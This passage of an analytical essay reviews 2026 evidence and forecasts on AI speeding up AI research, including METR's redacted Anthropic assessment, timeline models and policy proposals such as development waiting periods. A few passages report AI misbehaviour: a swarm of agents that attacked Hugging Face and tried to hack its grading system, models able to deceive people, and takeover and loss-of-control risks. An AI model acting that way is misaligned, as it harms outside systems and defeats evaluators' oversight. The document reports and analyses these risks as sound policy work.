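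The estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, not only Anthropic. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

A single large improvement can also look like a lasting change of speed. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and a new family of larger models adds 10 points once. The index rises 25 points that year, so progress seems 1.7 times as fast, but it rises only 15 points the next year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and suspected that Anthropic's Mythos models had caused a jump of this kind. A jump alone did not explain the data, but a jump followed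 by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models are inconsistent with a single step up and no change of pace, although the released models alone could be explained that way. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, though it may be well below a doubling.

### What METR could not publish

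Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

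Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and Bot Mutiny lists some reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

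What Anthropic told the public had already differed slightly from what it told METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

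### Why a doubling is a large effect

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the contribution from computing power stayed the same, software would have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. If software had already supplied two-thirds of the progress, its contribution would have to grow 2.5-fold to double the total.

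Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and only labour increases, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour.

The table shows the results of this reasoning for several possible speed-ups, assuming that software used to account for between half and two-thirds of all progress and that only AI's help to researchers has changed.

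| Overall progress | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Cotra raises the figure for a doubling to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The figure means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Employing ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate one another's work.

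The calculation also makes the uncertainty look much larger, because METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to anything from about twice to 25 times as much research labour. AI would be a very good tool at the low end of that range and would be doing most of the research at the high end.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Most of its reasons are redacted.

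Anthropic's staff had said in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast, close to Cotra's figure of ten. This agreement only weakly supports that figure, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

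Controlled trials have become difficult too, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated AI's benefits.

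*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the strongest case against the 80% figure. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to the trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also want to give them more computing power, so productivity and computing power probably grew together.

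Tadepalli doubts the staff's estimates as well. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

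OpenAI's question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the two companies may differ. But asking people what they would give up is probably a better test than asking them to name a multiple. AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This favours Christiano's view that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent, over the view that AI will start improving AI suddenly. It is little evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction, which concerns a different kind of algorithm.

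### Will the acceleration feed itself?

A faster pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

- *Better AI provides more research labour.* Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a great deal of labour.
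- *More labour produces more research.* He changed his mind only slightly. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, extra labour clearly helps even when growth in training compute doesn't speed up. But scarce computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
- *More research produces better AI.* He thinks this link is a bit stronger than before, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find than expected.

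He now thinks the third position, a rapid loop inside AI research, is more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

This feedback loop has not clearly put one company far ahead of the others. Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind's latest public models have largely caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, even though DeepMind's own figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. The gap between the companies' unreleased models may be wider, but as far as outsiders can tell, the evidence favors Hanson's expectation that many projects will advance together over Yudkowsky's that one will leave the rest behind.

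### What the companies measure themselves

In September, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first measure rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic built it by collecting about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouping them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

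By August 2026, AI led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration between people and AI, but AI did none of it entirely alone.

The rise is steep, but Claude was rating its own role, and ratings of who leads a task don't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI takes over tasks that used to fill a quarter of researchers' time, and the other tasks take as long as before, the work goes only about a third faster. The ratings support the prediction that AI will take over research before most other work, but they don't establish that progress will then accelerate.

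OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, reports that the company had built an "automated research intern". The system can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

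### Longer tasks and harder judgments

Public benchmarks had shown signs of faster progress earlier in the year. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this task length had already risen from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newer model.

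METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse when it had to use judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the weak results.

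This supports the "growing chasm" Kapoor and his colleagues see between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones. It also limits what follows from the Anthropic assessment, since a company could double its pace on well-specified tasks while its models improved much more slowly at choosing research directions.

The public Epoch Capabilities Index may have the same limitation. Epoch AI used it and three other measures to test whether AI progress had sped up, and warned that any acceleration might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

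Several of these measures clearly began to rise faster around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in 2024. New training methods probably explain most of that change, so faster progress is not by itself a sign that AI is doing the research. METR's comparison period began before those models arrived. If progress was unusually slow in the first months of that period, the recent speedup looks larger than it should.

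### From 65 percent to five months ahead

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has been comparing its scenario with what has happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on one coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

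By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also begun to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubled every five months. He expected a company to prefer AI alone to human programmers once the speed-up reached 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

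METR's assessment then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated on 10 November that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though the comparison does not cover the scenario's other predictions. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%.

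They used several methods:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's measure of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
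| Use Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The close agreement provides limited reassurance, because several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic. The last method is especially fragile because it keeps only the matching runs, which are a few extreme cases. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

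The August estimates help explain why the model's probability was so low. If coding was twice as fast and the gain doubled every five months, it would have been about 2.5 times as fast by November. The table of speed-ups implies that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes four to six times as much research labour, and coding is only part of that labour. Lifland and colleagues considered several errors in their settings and in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. METR may also have overestimated AI's contribution, in which case the model was less wrong than it seems.

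Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings but less confident about 2027. He put the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

### Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil in November

Paul Christiano has long been the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In an interview published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if companies did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He said the risk of an AI takeover in the same period was closer to 10% than 1%.

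This is hard to reconcile with the economic side of Christiano's earlier view, though he could still be right that AI improves by degrees. World output has not yet doubled within four years, and it could not do so by late 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output later doubled within one year, the takeoff would probably be fast by his own test.

In an interview with Patel on 27 November, Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50%, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both thought these odds were high enough that the world needed a serious plan.

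Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what would happen once AI could do AI research. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate the research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a great deal after that, and AI's current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn, to disappear quickly. Erdil doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own development through better software if computing power stayed fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040, so most of the probability he gives to superintelligence before 2029 seems to depend on this feedback loop working.

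Erdil expects rapid progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo could accept both predictions, so they would not settle the argument. The better test would be whether progress kept accelerating at a company that had automated nearly all its research. Kokotajlo would expect it to, while Erdil thinks the gains would probably soon fade.

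## What the expected speed implies for policy

Kokotajlo and Erdil both want a serious plan for superintelligence, and what the plan should include seems to depend on how fast AI will improve. A sudden jump would require solving the safety problems beforehand, while a gradual takeoff would leave time to learn from early failures. Each of these inferences needs a further assumption.

Researchers can solve a problem before it arrives only if they can already study it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they mostly couldn't in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. He compares safety work on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to deceive people and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. But if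 a jump came from a new kind of algorithm, as Byrnes expects, today's models might be the wrong ones to study. Expecting a jump would then be a reason to delay, but researchers would have little idea how to use the time.

A gradual takeoff provides warnings, but they help only if someone acts on them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei admits the damage was small enough to dismiss. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

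The warning had some effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Anthropic began to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and that a White House accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Yet *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm, and people may get used to warnings this frequent.

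In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A three-year takeoff is slow by some definitions, but a government could easily spend that long passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it.

### A decisive advantage without a jump

Many people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect it to keep power spread out, because the leader would always have rivals that were only slightly weaker and could form a coalition against it. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might still become powerful enough to take over the world.

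Kokotajlo had in mind a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A three-year lead would equal 30 years of ordinary progress at 10 times the usual speed, as would a lead of about four months at 100 times. He thought leads of this size had been decisive for countries in the past, and that a leading project could protect its lead by hoarding its discoveries.

Faster progress could make today's gaps between AI developers very important. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If progress became ten times as fast and the gaps stayed the same length, a six-month lead over China would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

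But the gaps might not stay the same length. Suppose a rival now takes six months to copy an advance. If copying also became ten times as fast, it would take about 18 days, and the leader would still be ahead by only six months of progress at the current pace. Kokotajlo's argument fails if leaks speed up this much. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of the argument's key steps "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

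The leader would also have to turn better technology into power over everyone else. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first and did not try to conquer the world. A decisive advantage therefore seems less likely in a gradual takeoff than after a jump, though still possible. Strong security keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states, but it also lengthens the leader's lead.

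### Is it safer to build AI sooner?

In February 2023, OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and Beyond", in which Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI would arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought an early start would make coordination easier and leave less unused hardware for AI to expand into.

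Suppose the first AGI needs 10,000 chips. If the world has a million suitable chips, the AGI's owners can expand it at most 100-fold before they have to wait for factories to make more. If AGI arrives several years later, when there are 100 million chips, they can expand it up to 10,000-fold without waiting.

The weakness of this argument is that the number of chips depends on demand as well as on the date. Suppose the world's stock grows 1.5-fold a year if AI companies hold back and threefold a year if they race, and that racing brings AGI in four years instead of eight. The stock would then grow 81-fold before AGI arrived, compared with 26-fold if the companies held back. They would already be using most of these chips, which limits how suddenly they could expand, but a software explosion doesn't need idle chips. OpenAI's success helped to start a chip boom, and in February 2024 the *Wall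 Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production.

Building sooner also leaves less time to prepare. If it brought AGI forward by three years and lengthened the takeoff by one, people would have three fewer years with weaker systems and one more year with stronger ones. That could be a good trade if Amodei is right that weak systems teach researchers very little. But companies would have to spend the extra year on safety, even though they could make more money by improving their models.

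OpenAI never ruled out slowing down later. Its 2023 essay said that leading developers might one day have to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a July 2026 statement in which the company said that acceleration might become so great that the world would need to pace AI progress.

### Thresholds for acceleration

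OpenAI was responding to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It pointed out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues warned that a year's worth of advances might take only weeks, though they said this was far from certain. Olson reports that they still called for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause some AI work. They wanted governments to prepare early because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". This is a good argument even if an explosion is fairly unlikely, as long as governments would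 need more time to prepare than an explosion would give them.

Anthropic had already put a speed threshold into its safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

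An earlier version could have meant doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic later clarified that these are different. The difference is large, since Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes about ten times as much research labour.

People with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who saw only the public evidence, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it.

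On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, but did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was only about that model, while the statement to investors was about the direction of the company's research.

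Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It does not oblige the company to slow down. The plans that Zinner describes include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

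### How much time the new limits would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

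Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start from better methods.

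The waiting periods would do more. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for the first two milestones. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same AI Futures Project model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
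|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the takeoff. An earlier version of the model behind them had badly underestimated AI's acceleration by November, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. It is easier to believe the general result, that a waiting period has little effect at first and a much larger one when progress is extremely fast. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse at first. If AI's contribution to research doubled every five months, a model 60 days behind would contribute about 76% as much as the newest one. If it doubled every month, the older model would contribute only 25% as much.

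The waiting period resembles the delayed neutrons that made Fermi's reactor slow enough to control by hand, because it lengthens the time between generations. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which instead reduces the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If the feedback in AI research is strong enough to cause an explosion, a waiting period alone would probably slow the explosion without preventing it.

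Even the longer wait gains much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because America's lead is too short for it to slow down alone for that long. In July, his organisation proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85, and thinks the only safe choice is to stop.

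Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work and moderate caution would be enough.

Amodei and Lifland both think AI may soon speed up its own development dramatically. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and whether China would cooperate, so agreeing on the speed of takeoff would not settle what to do.

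### Preparing instead of slowing down

People who expect AI to change society slowly often put resilience ahead of limits on development. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most defences against misuse should be outside the AI model. A model that writes a marketing email can't easily detect whether the email is meant for fraud, but email filters and web browsers can catch suspicious messages and links. They also opposed restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one failure could then affect everyone.

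This approach depends little on a forecast, since better computer security and disease monitoring would be useful even if AI improved slowly. But defences have to spread through the same organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly. A hospital may need years to replace its old software, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. Resilience also offers little protection against a superintelligence that can find ways around most defences, which is the case that worries Lifland.

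Some people who expect a fast takeoff want broad preparation too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They reject the view that we only need to align AI, which would then solve our other problems. People might also face new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, and questions about the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. If a century of progress took ten years, 30 years' worth would happen while a law took three years to pass.

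### Is there a last moment to act?

The idea of a single moment helps people write rules, because a rule needs a condition that triggers it. Amodei wants a principled line before what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Lawmakers who draw that line will be choosing how much risk to accept, since progress need not change abruptly there.

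The same idea becomes misleading if people assume they will recognise the moment when it comes. In a November filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. It also warned that, as AI does more of the company's work, people might lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand or control. This could happen one process at a time, without a clear moment when people lost control.

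Stopping AI development can also become harder long before AI is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion but has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. He thinks its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. Each new contract makes a long pause more expensive for the company and its suppliers. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect some opportunities to close before there is a superintelligence to ask for advice. A government that plans to intervene only after an intelligence explosion has clearly begun might no longer have the inspectors, legal powers or international agreements it would need.
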